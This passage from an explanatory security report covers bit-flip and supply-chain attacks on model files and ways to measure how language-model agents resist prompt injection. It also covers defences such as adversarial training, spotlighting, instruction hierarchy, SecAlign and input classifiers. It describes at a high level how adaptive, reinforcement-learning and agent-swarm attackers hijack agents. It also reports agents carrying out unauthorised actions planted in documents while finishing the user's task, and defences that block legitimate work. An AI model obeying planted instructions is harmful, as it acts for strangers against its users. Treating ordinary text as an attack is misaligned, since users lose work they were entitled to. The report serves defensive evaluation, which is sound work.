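| Access to the machine | Runs a program on the same GPU as the victim | Runs a program on the same computer as the victim |
| Knowledge of the model | Little, if the aim is only damage | All the weights |
| Access to inputs | None | Must send an input with the trigger |
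| Hardware conditions | Vulnerable GPU memory, error correction off | Vulnerable main memory, with a weak bit in the right place |

Both attacks require running a program on the victim's hardware, but neither requires physical access to the chips. An attacker could do this if a cloud provider shares one machine among several customers. Needing to know all the weights is less of an obstacle when the victim uses a model that anyone can download, as many companies do.

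The results also don't necessarily apply to other systems. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. Both studies measured effects on image classifiers, so they don't show that one flip could make a language model approve a particular payment. Models that store weights as small whole numbers are less exposed to extreme changes, because a whole number has no exponent to flip.

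### What integrity checks can catch

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. A provenance record, also called an attestation, states which build system made the file and from what source code. Each check compares the file with something the user already trusts, so none of them can detect a fault that was already there when the hash, signature or record was created.

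| Attack | Checks that can catch it | Checks it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a model file after publication | Hash or signature from the real publisher | Memory error correction |
| The publisher puts malicious code in a pickle file | Safetensors prevents it | Hash, signature |
| The publisher plants a backdoor in the weights | None of these | Hash, signature, safetensors |
| An attacker uploads a package with a stolen token | Hash recorded for an earlier version; a missing provenance record | Hash published with the malicious package |
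| An attacker takes over the build system | Hash recorded for an earlier version | Signature and provenance record from that system |
| An attacker flips a bit in memory | Error correction; repeated checks of the weights | Hash or signature checked only when the file loads |

The LiteLLM case shows the value of recorded hashes. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every library a program uses. Users who kept to an earlier version did not receive the malware. LiteLLM says its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected for the same reason. However, a lock file created during the attack would have locked in the malware.

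Fetching a tool by its exact hash is normally good practice, but it gives no protection if the hash belongs to a malicious version. BoostSecurity describes how the attackers altered Trivy's release workflow to fetch a tool this way, using the hash of a malicious version under a respected developer's name. The forged changes were unsigned, so BoostSecurity argues that a rule requiring signatures would have blocked them. But the same workflow gave the malicious tool access to Aqua Security's signing key, which would have let the attackers sign later files as the company.

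Provenance records would have helped more with LiteLLM than with some later attacks. The attackers uploaded LiteLLM from outside its build system, so if the project had normally published attestations (records of where a package was built), their absence would have been a warning. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's system for publishing attestations, which also replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones. ramimac reports that in another part of the campaign, the attackers ran code inside a project's build system, which then issued valid attestations for malicious software because the software had been built there.

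Waiting to install new versions can help when these checks fail. PyPI suggests a "cooldown" that blocks any version less than, say, three days old. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx within four hours, so a three-day delay would have kept both out. However, the delay holds back urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them, and it only works if someone else examines new releases early.

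Protection against bit flips has to work while the model is running. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit in each small block, which would have stopped GPUHammer's flips. NVIDIA recommends turning it on. According to the GPUHammer researchers, this slows models on the A6000 by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the GPU's memory. But in 2019, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed that Rowhammer could defeat error correction in some server memory by flipping enough bits together.

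A company can also compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy at regular intervals. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, which an A6000 can read in about a fiftieth of a second, so frequent checks are practical. An attacker could still use the backdoor between two checks. A simpler test that looks only for extreme values would catch a weight of 3.4 × 10³⁷ but might miss one of 1.6.

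## How to measure resistance to attack

To measure how well a system resists planted instructions or altered images, someone has to attack it and count how often the attacks work. The count depends on who attacks, what they know and how many times they may try. A company has no check for resistance as definite as comparing a model file's hash with the publisher's, which shows whether the files match.

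### Why a list of known attacks is not enough

The cheapest test is a static one. The tester collects attacks that worked against earlier models, runs them against the new system and reports the share that succeed. Suppose the invoice agent resists all 500 attacks on such a list. This does not establish that it is robust:

1. A claim of robustness covers every attack that the threat model allows, including attacks nobody has written yet. If s(a) is the probability that attack a succeeds, the claim is that even the highest value of s(a) is low.
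2. The list gives s(a) for only 500 attacks. The highest value among all possible attacks can't be lower than the highest on the list, but it can be much higher. One success would prove the agent vulnerable, whereas 500 failures leave the question open.
3. Past attacks are a poor sample of future ones, because attackers find out what fails and try something else.
4. Published lists also become easier to pass, because developers can train on them. A filter that blocked exactly those 500 texts would get a perfect score and stop nothing new.

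Testing a system against a longer list of attacks doesn't help much, since the attacker can still choose one that isn't on it. For example, a version of the Go program KataGo beat the original adversary in every game, but lost many games to the same adversary after it had trained further.

An adaptive evaluation replaces the list with an attacker who studies the defence and keeps revising the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. They add that even an adaptive test can't prove a defence robust. It can only show that the testers failed to break the defence, so the value of the result depends on how hard they tried.

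Strong attacks are harder to produce for language models than for image classifiers. Projected gradient descent gives researchers a strong attack on images that takes little compute, but text has no equivalent. One well-known gradient method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find 20 tokens to add to a prompt. Many developers have therefore tested their defences with old lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in research on image attacks ten years earlier.

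### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defence, they chose whichever of four kinds of attack seemed most likely to work:

- gradient-based attacks, which adapt the methods used on images
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from the attempts that succeed
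- search, in which a program repeatedly varies the most promising attempts
- human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition

Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

| Kind of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
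| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Static and adaptive tests differed most when they used the same benchmark. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted instructions, but the adaptive search reached 96% on the same tasks. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

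The human attackers broke every defence they faced. They succeeded in all of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence can therefore withstand a good automated attack and still be weak. The comparison is between the combined work of hundreds of people and one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced roughly the test that its developers had used, and those tests differ in difficulty. Some attacks also had help that a criminal might lack. For example, the search against filters received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. The results are still strong evidence that the original near-zero rates were a poor guide to how the defences would perform against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks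 by hand, because the models often used to score such tests can also be fooled.

### Attackers with less time and money

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker has ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing power that would take. One objection is that most real attackers have far less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that model, makes a related point about those tests: real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

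The objection is right about how often attacks will happen. A dishonest supplier who sends the invoice agent 10,000 hostile emails will probably lose the customer before finding one that works. A defence that forces an attacker to send 10,000 emails instead of one is therefore worth having, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks.

A defence that relies on attacks taking a lot of effort needs a measurement of that effort, which the near-zero rates didn't include. Encryption also relies on effort, but breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no comparable protection if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. The effort may also be needed only once. In the Arena competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others, so a criminal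 could buy or copy an attack that someone else had developed.

### Success after k attempts

One way to account for an attacker's effort is to report the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Competing models had rates as high as 92%.

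Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes the test behind these figures. Gray Swan, which also ran the Arena, built the test from attacks that thousands of expert participants had written in an earlier contest, keeping those that worked on several models. The card charts indirect injection both alone and combined with direct injection and jailbreaks. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart it used, so the figures may include all three kinds of attack.

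If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for false road signs. With p = 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The published rates are lower after ten attempts and much lower after 100.

The likeliest explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose there are 100 scenarios. In 37 of them the attacks never work, and in each of the other 63 an attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%, but further attempts achieve nothing in the 37 safe scenarios:

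| Attempts | Published rate | Equal difficulty | 63 weak and 37 safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The close fit doesn't prove that the scenarios divide so neatly, because three published numbers can fit many other patterns, including a gradual range from easy to hard. Similar attacks that fail for the same reason would also flatten the curve. "Safe" means safe from attacks that people had already written, and a new kind of attack could succeed in some of the 37.

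Differences in difficulty between scenarios matter to buyers because hardly any of them face the average risk. In this example, the average rate is 4.7%, but a company whose agent resembles a weak scenario faces a 7.5% risk from one attack and almost certain failure after 100. A company whose agent resembles a safe scenario faces neither.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first try and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Repetition alone explains part of that rise, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each have a 14% chance of at least one success.

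The same experiment shows that averages can hide differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. The sample was small, so the true rate for Opus 4.6 in that scenario could plausibly be from 36% to 80%.

### What developers report

Anthropic stopped using the benchmark on which it tested Opus 4.5 because its models had scored close to the best possible result for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished between them. The replacement has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic reports that on this new benchmark, an attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of cases with one attempt and 5.5% with 15. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. This is an improvement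 on Opus 4.8, but neither model's rates can be compared with the 4.7% and 33.6% for Opus 4.5, which come from different attacks on different tasks.

Anthropic ran the same test on competitors' models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that OpenAI family. The rates for the less capable GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were 30.4% and 43.9%. The Claude models had no added safeguards, while the competitors' public services may have had some, which if anything favoured the competitors. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the attacks were a fixed list, so a low rate has the same weakness as any other static result.

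Anthropic's other tests use attackers that refine their methods. Shade, a tool from Gray Swan, attacks coding agents and agents that operate a screen. Anthropic tests browser agents with attacks by professional red-teamers. Each cell below gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. Both models used extended thinking, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

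| Test and attempts per scenario | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Operating a screen, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Operating a screen, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
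| Browser, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every row, but the two numbers in each cell can differ widely. In coding, the attack success rate was only 0.56%, but an attacker with 200 attempts broke about a third of the scenarios. All of the successful attacks on Opus 5 when it was operating a screen came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

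No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but attacks could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios. The attacker in the coding test had learned its methods on earlier models and did not adjust them to Opus 5, so that test was only partly adaptive.

"With safeguards" can mean different things even for the same model. VentureBeat reports that the card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, gave a browser rate of 0.5% with safeguards. The July figure of 0.08% comes from a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode, which checks what the agent reads and blocks dangerous tool calls. According to VentureBeat, customers who build on the model through Anthropic's API don't get the browser safeguards, so the figure without safeguards is the relevant one for them.

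Resistance also depends on the model's settings. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more resistant in coding but less resistant in the browser. Without it, the attack success rates were 17.44% in coding and 17.8% in the browser.

A perfect score on an adaptive test can also go out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had resisted every Shade attack when operating a screen, even with 200 attempts. The company said it would develop stronger attacks. Attacks later succeeded against Opus 4.8 in half of the scenarios, which may therefore reflect a better attacker, a less resistant model or both.

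Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of spring 2026 and found no two that measured the same thing:

- OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. The previous model had scored 0.998.
- Google claimed greater resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no number.
- Meta reported that its separate filters cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, which measures the filters and not a particular model.

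OpenAI's score comes from known attacks on one kind of tool, so it may not be as much better than Anthropic's 31.5% in the browser as it looks. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, its fall from 0.998 to 0.963 means that successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Gray Swan's tests could become a common standard. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists Shade and Gray Swan's injection benchmark among its pre-release tests. Two developers' results would still be comparable only if both used the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards.

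### An attacker trained on a series of models

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) showed how much a result can depend on the attacker. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, with 4 billion parameters, to write planted instructions. Earlier versions of this method didn't work against strong targets because every attempt failed, so the attacker had no successes to learn from. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against a curriculum of increasingly resistant models.

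The test, AgentDyn, has 560 cases in which an agent handles shopping, software projects or everyday tasks. The attacker had ten attempts per case:

| Target | Earlier trained attackers, ten attempts | New attacker, one attempt | New attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 18.3% | 45.0% |

A tester using the best earlier methods would have reported that both models resisted every attack. In the new results for Terra, the cases again differed in difficulty. If every attempt had independently had an 18.3% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded within ten attempts in about 87% of cases. It actually succeeded within ten attempts in 58.3% of the software cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases.

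The attacker also worked on six models that it had never trained against. Its success rate within ten attempts ranged from 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% on a DeepSeek model, and was 47.3% on GPT-6 Luna. AgentDyn's standard fixed attack failed every time on five of the six. On the sixth, which has a defence designed to resist adaptive attacks, the fixed attack succeeded 3.6% of the time and the trained attacker 87.1%.

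Training the attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised its success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same attacker then reached 73.9% on version 1.3, although Meta had reported that it was more resistant to injection.

The count of ten attempts excludes the many queries the attacker made during training, though the trained attacker also works on other models. A more important limit is that most targets were smaller or cheaper models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker trained on Terra succeeded in 2.9% of attempts, and in 7.3% of cases when given ten attempts. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against Sol. They note that an earlier version of their attacker had started with similarly low rates against Terra, but that doesn't establish how much training against Sol would improve the results. All the attacks also took place in simulated environments, with invented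 goals.

### Swarms of attacking agents

By autumn 2026, attacks taken from the Arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. They had 16 AI agents, in eight teams, search for an attack. The agents worked in parallel, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Each agent could test 20 attempts, so the swarm had up to 320 queries per scenario.

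Each of the 100 scenarios combined a user's task with an unrelated tool call that the attacker wanted, such as recording a blood pressure reading during a request to book a tutor. An attack succeeded only if the target called the right tool with almost exactly the right details. The study reports the share of scenarios in which the target resisted, which the table converts to attack success. The attacker in each case was Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest one tested.

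| Target | Success within 150 queries | Success within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attack success rate against Argon more than doubled when the query budget roughly doubled, so 34% is unlikely to be the most a patient attacker could achieve. The attacker's ability mattered as much as its budget. Swarms run by weaker Gemini models succeeded against Argon in at most about 1% of scenarios within 150 queries. A developer that tested Argon only with older models would have concluded that it was almost immune.

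Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows its user's instructions separately from whether it recognizes danger. A model that records an unwanted blood pressure reading might still refuse to send money to a stranger, so the rates are good evidence about whether a model follows strangers' instructions but weaker evidence about whether it would help with theft. They also argue that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence, though they didn't test one.

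The researchers also switched off the safety classifiers and outside defences for the Gemini models, so the table doesn't describe Google's products. They ran one small test with those defences on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios, a budget of 25 queries and GLM-5.3 as the attacker. The swarm broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 scenarios, and a public attack tool broke it in 2. The difference between 6 of 80 and the 99% in the table doesn't measure how well the defences work, because the scenarios, the attacker and the budget all changed too.

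### What a robustness claim must state

A reader can judge a claim of robustness only if it states:

- **The threat model.** This includes details such as whether the attacker can see the model's reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against Argon in 8% of scenarios when it could read Argon's reasoning, and in none when it couldn't.
- **The system.** This includes the model's version and settings, the tools it can use and every safeguard that was on. If customers can buy the model without the safeguards, they need both results.
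- **The attacker.** Did the attacker know the defence and adapt to it, or only replay old attacks? If a model wrote the attacks, which model was it?
- **The budget.** The number of attempts per scenario belongs beside every rate, along with any practice on the target beforehand.
- **The count.** Readers need the share of attempts and the share of scenarios that failed, the number of scenarios and the margin of error.
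- **The meaning of success.** The Arena's requirement that attacks stay hidden lowered its rates, for example. The claim should also name who or what judged the results.
- **The cost to honest users.** An agent that refuses every invoice can't make a false payment, so a low success rate means little without the share of ordinary work that the agent still completes.

For the invoice agent, such a claim might read: "In September, outside testers who knew our filters tried to cause a false payment by sending invoices. They succeeded in 3 of 60 scenarios, making up to 200 attempts at each with all safeguards on. The agent still handled 97% of legitimate invoices correctly." The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the filters, or when a stronger attacking model became available.

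## Training and filtering against attacks

A developer can try to lower the attack success rate by changing the model or by adding software that screens its inputs and outputs. For image classifiers, the developer can specify exactly which changes an attacker may make to an image, train against the worst of them, and sometimes prove that none will work. Nobody can specify every sentence that might hijack an agent in the same way, so training and filtering for language models depend on examples of attacks.

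### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model's training inputs while it learns and teaches it to answer them correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) framed this as a min-max problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the same formulation:

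minimise, over the weights θ, the average over all training examples of [the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ. The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from the definition of an adversarial example, and the rest is ordinary training. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a damaging change to each image. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.
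3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.
4. Repeat with a new batch and new attacks, because the most damaging changes depend on the current weights.

This training changes which signs of forgery the linear invoice classifier relies on. Suppose the forged invoice's score of 1 comes from 1,000 faint signs, each with a value of 0.01 and a weight of 0.1. An attacker who can change each input by 0.02 can turn every 0.01 into −0.01, which lowers the score to −1. Each faint sign then counts towards the wrong answer, so training shrinks its weight towards zero. A clear sign with a value of 1, such as a mismatched account number, would lose only 0.02, so the classifier comes to rely on clear signs instead. It now resists the attack, but it will pass a forgery that only the faint signs would have revealed.

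### The cost in accuracy and computing

That loss of useful signs is one reason why adversarial training makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attacks on image classifiers, by comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. With changes limited to 8/255, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. With a limit of 4/255, the average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the losses were 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points.

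Training also takes much more computing power, because each training step includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Faster methods attack with a single gradient step, but the model can learn to resist only that attack and remain vulnerable to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a leading fast method failed this way in half of its runs. Adding a safeguard prevented the failure in all four runs tested and gave 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The only method in the comparison that did better used several attack steps and took several times as much computation.

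### The best results on RobustBench

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if another attack does more damage. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for changes up to 8/255 included these results:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| The 2017 min-max method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
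| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), the best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary model on unaltered images, but it is a larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the best model was 42.66% accurate under attack and 75.22% accurate on unaltered images.

The leaderboard accepts attacks other than AutoAttack because AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design.

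The leaderboard lists no defended CIFAR-10 models from after 2024. This may be because developers stopped submitting them, but Bartoldson and colleagues also give a reason to expect slow progress. Training their best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

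They also estimate that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some no longer match their original labels. The study was small, but it suggests the leaderboard counts some reasonable answers as mistakes. The gap between 73.71% and 90% would still be a real weakness on a task where ordinary models are almost perfect without an attacker.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training can't rule out an attack that PGD missed. Randomized smoothing can, within a stated limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the method:

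1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change with a Euclidean norm below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

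R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because an attacker who changes the input only moves the centre of a wide cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share of votes for each answer can change only gradually. Cohen and colleagues calculated how fast the winning share could fall for the worst possible classifier, which is linear. For that classifier, the share starts at Φ(1.28) = 90% and falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). A change of size 0.5 therefore leaves at least 61% of the votes for the original answer, and a change of 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's design, so it also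 applies to large neural networks.

A program can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so it estimates a lower bound from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Classifying a photograph without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
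|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger radius generally needs more noise, which also hides details that the classifier needs.

### What the certificate does not cover

The certified changes are small. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 steps out of 255 to one number in an image, or 16 steps to each of 100 numbers. But a standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers, and changing them all by one step gives a norm of about 1.5. Rotating the image or putting a sticker on the object would usually exceed the limit too. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, and others have proved limits on what it can achieve.

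The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the classifier labels a forged invoice as genuine, the certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same after any small change. It covers only the image that reaches the classifier, so an image-scaling attack could still replace the invoice before then. It also doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is larger than R.

An attacker can also make the program decline to answer, which it does when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than R can cause this. This creates more work if the company sends those invoices to a clerk. If the company pays them by default, the attacker gets a wrong decision without changing the certified answer.

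### Marking untrusted text

An agent's developer can put markers around outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them, as in spotlighting. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a company can use either with a model it doesn't control.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The defences included PromptGuard and PIGuard, which are classifiers, and MELON, which checks the agent's tool calls. The study tried each of five fixed attacks once on each of 420 cases from AgentDojo, and also tested 97 tasks without an attack.

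| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

Spotlighting helped little and lowered ordinary usefulness by about four points. Its main weakness is that an attacker can imitate the formatting that marks who wrote what. An attack that did this succeeded 45.7% of the time with Spotlighting and 46.2% without it. Sandwiching reduced the same attack's success rate to 17.4%, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat both methods almost every time.

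### Training a priority among instructions

A developer can train the model to rank instructions by source, instead of relying on a prompt to explain the markers. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools has no authority of its own. During training, the developer gives the model examples in which these sources conflict and rewards it for following the one with higher priority.

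OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has had this priority training, known as Instruction Hierarchy. In tests by He and colleagues, fixed attacks hijacked it 47.3% of the time with one attempt. A search that revised its attacks succeeded in 92.5% of 40 cases within 248 attempts. The model completed 50.5% of ordinary tasks. Priority training was not enough to protect this model, but the tests didn't include a version without it, so we can't tell how much the training helped or whether it made the model less useful.

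A ranking determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict, but a planted instruction can avoid an obvious conflict. *SecPO* (2026), which describes another training defence, examined the attacks that still worked on its model. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the agent was asked to repair a software installation and did so, but it also did an unrelated programming job that the project's documentation had added to the request. In one set of tests, the agent still completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would miss them.

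### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign train a model on prompts that contain planted instructions. In StruQ, a program puts the user's instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt, and removes any imitation of the separators from the data. The model then learns from examples in which the data contains an instruction but the correct answer does not follow it. Training raises log p(g | z), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer g in response to the whole prompt z.

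StruQ teaches the model what to say. SecAlign also teaches it to avoid the answer b that the attacker wants, by training it to raise the difference log p(g | z) − log p(b | z) relative to the original model.

In tests by He and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign, a later version, cut the success rate of fixed attacks with one attempt from 13.5% to 0.8%. Against an attacker that revised its text over up to 248 attempts, the rate fell only from 17.5% to 12.5%, a difference of two cases in 40. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell by about a quarter, from 40.2% to 29.9%.

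He and colleagues trained the same Llama model on automatically generated attacks, using an objective similar to StruQ's, but didn't test StruQ itself. The trained model completed only 15.5% or 16.5% of ordinary tasks, depending on the attacks used, probably because it had learned to stop whenever the data contained something that looked like an order. Many legitimate documents contain such text, including invoices that say "Pay within 30 days".

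Both methods fail mainly because the model learns from particular examples. StruQ and SecAlign used template-based or handwritten attacks, and a new attack may redirect the model in a way none of them did. Nasr and colleagues broke both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign with adaptive attacks. Their result is compatible with the 12.5% above because that figure came from a much weaker attacking model with 4 billion parameters.

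### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A separate classifier can screen text before the agent reads it. PromptGuard and PIGuard are models trained to recognise planted instructions, and the surrounding program discards any text they flag. PIGuard cut the average success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.3%. PromptGuard stopped two of the five attacks completely, but another succeeded 31.2% of the time, probably because that attack looked less like the ones PromptGuard was trained on.

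The classifiers PromptGuard and PIGuard did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance on ordinary tasks, but PromptGuard reduced Llama-3.1-8B's from 40.2% to 32.0%, and PIGuard reduced it to 35.1%. Both also blocked useful information during attacks, because discarding a whole document removes the facts the user needs along with the planted instruction. Under attack, Qwen3-4B completed 25.5% of users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 44.5% without protection. Someone could therefore stop an agent from reading a document by adding an obvious attack to it.

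False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose the invoice agent reads 4,000 invoices a month, one of which contains an attack, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the classifier also catches the attack, the clerk receives about 41 alarms, only one of which is real, and may dismiss the real one after dismissing so many false ones.

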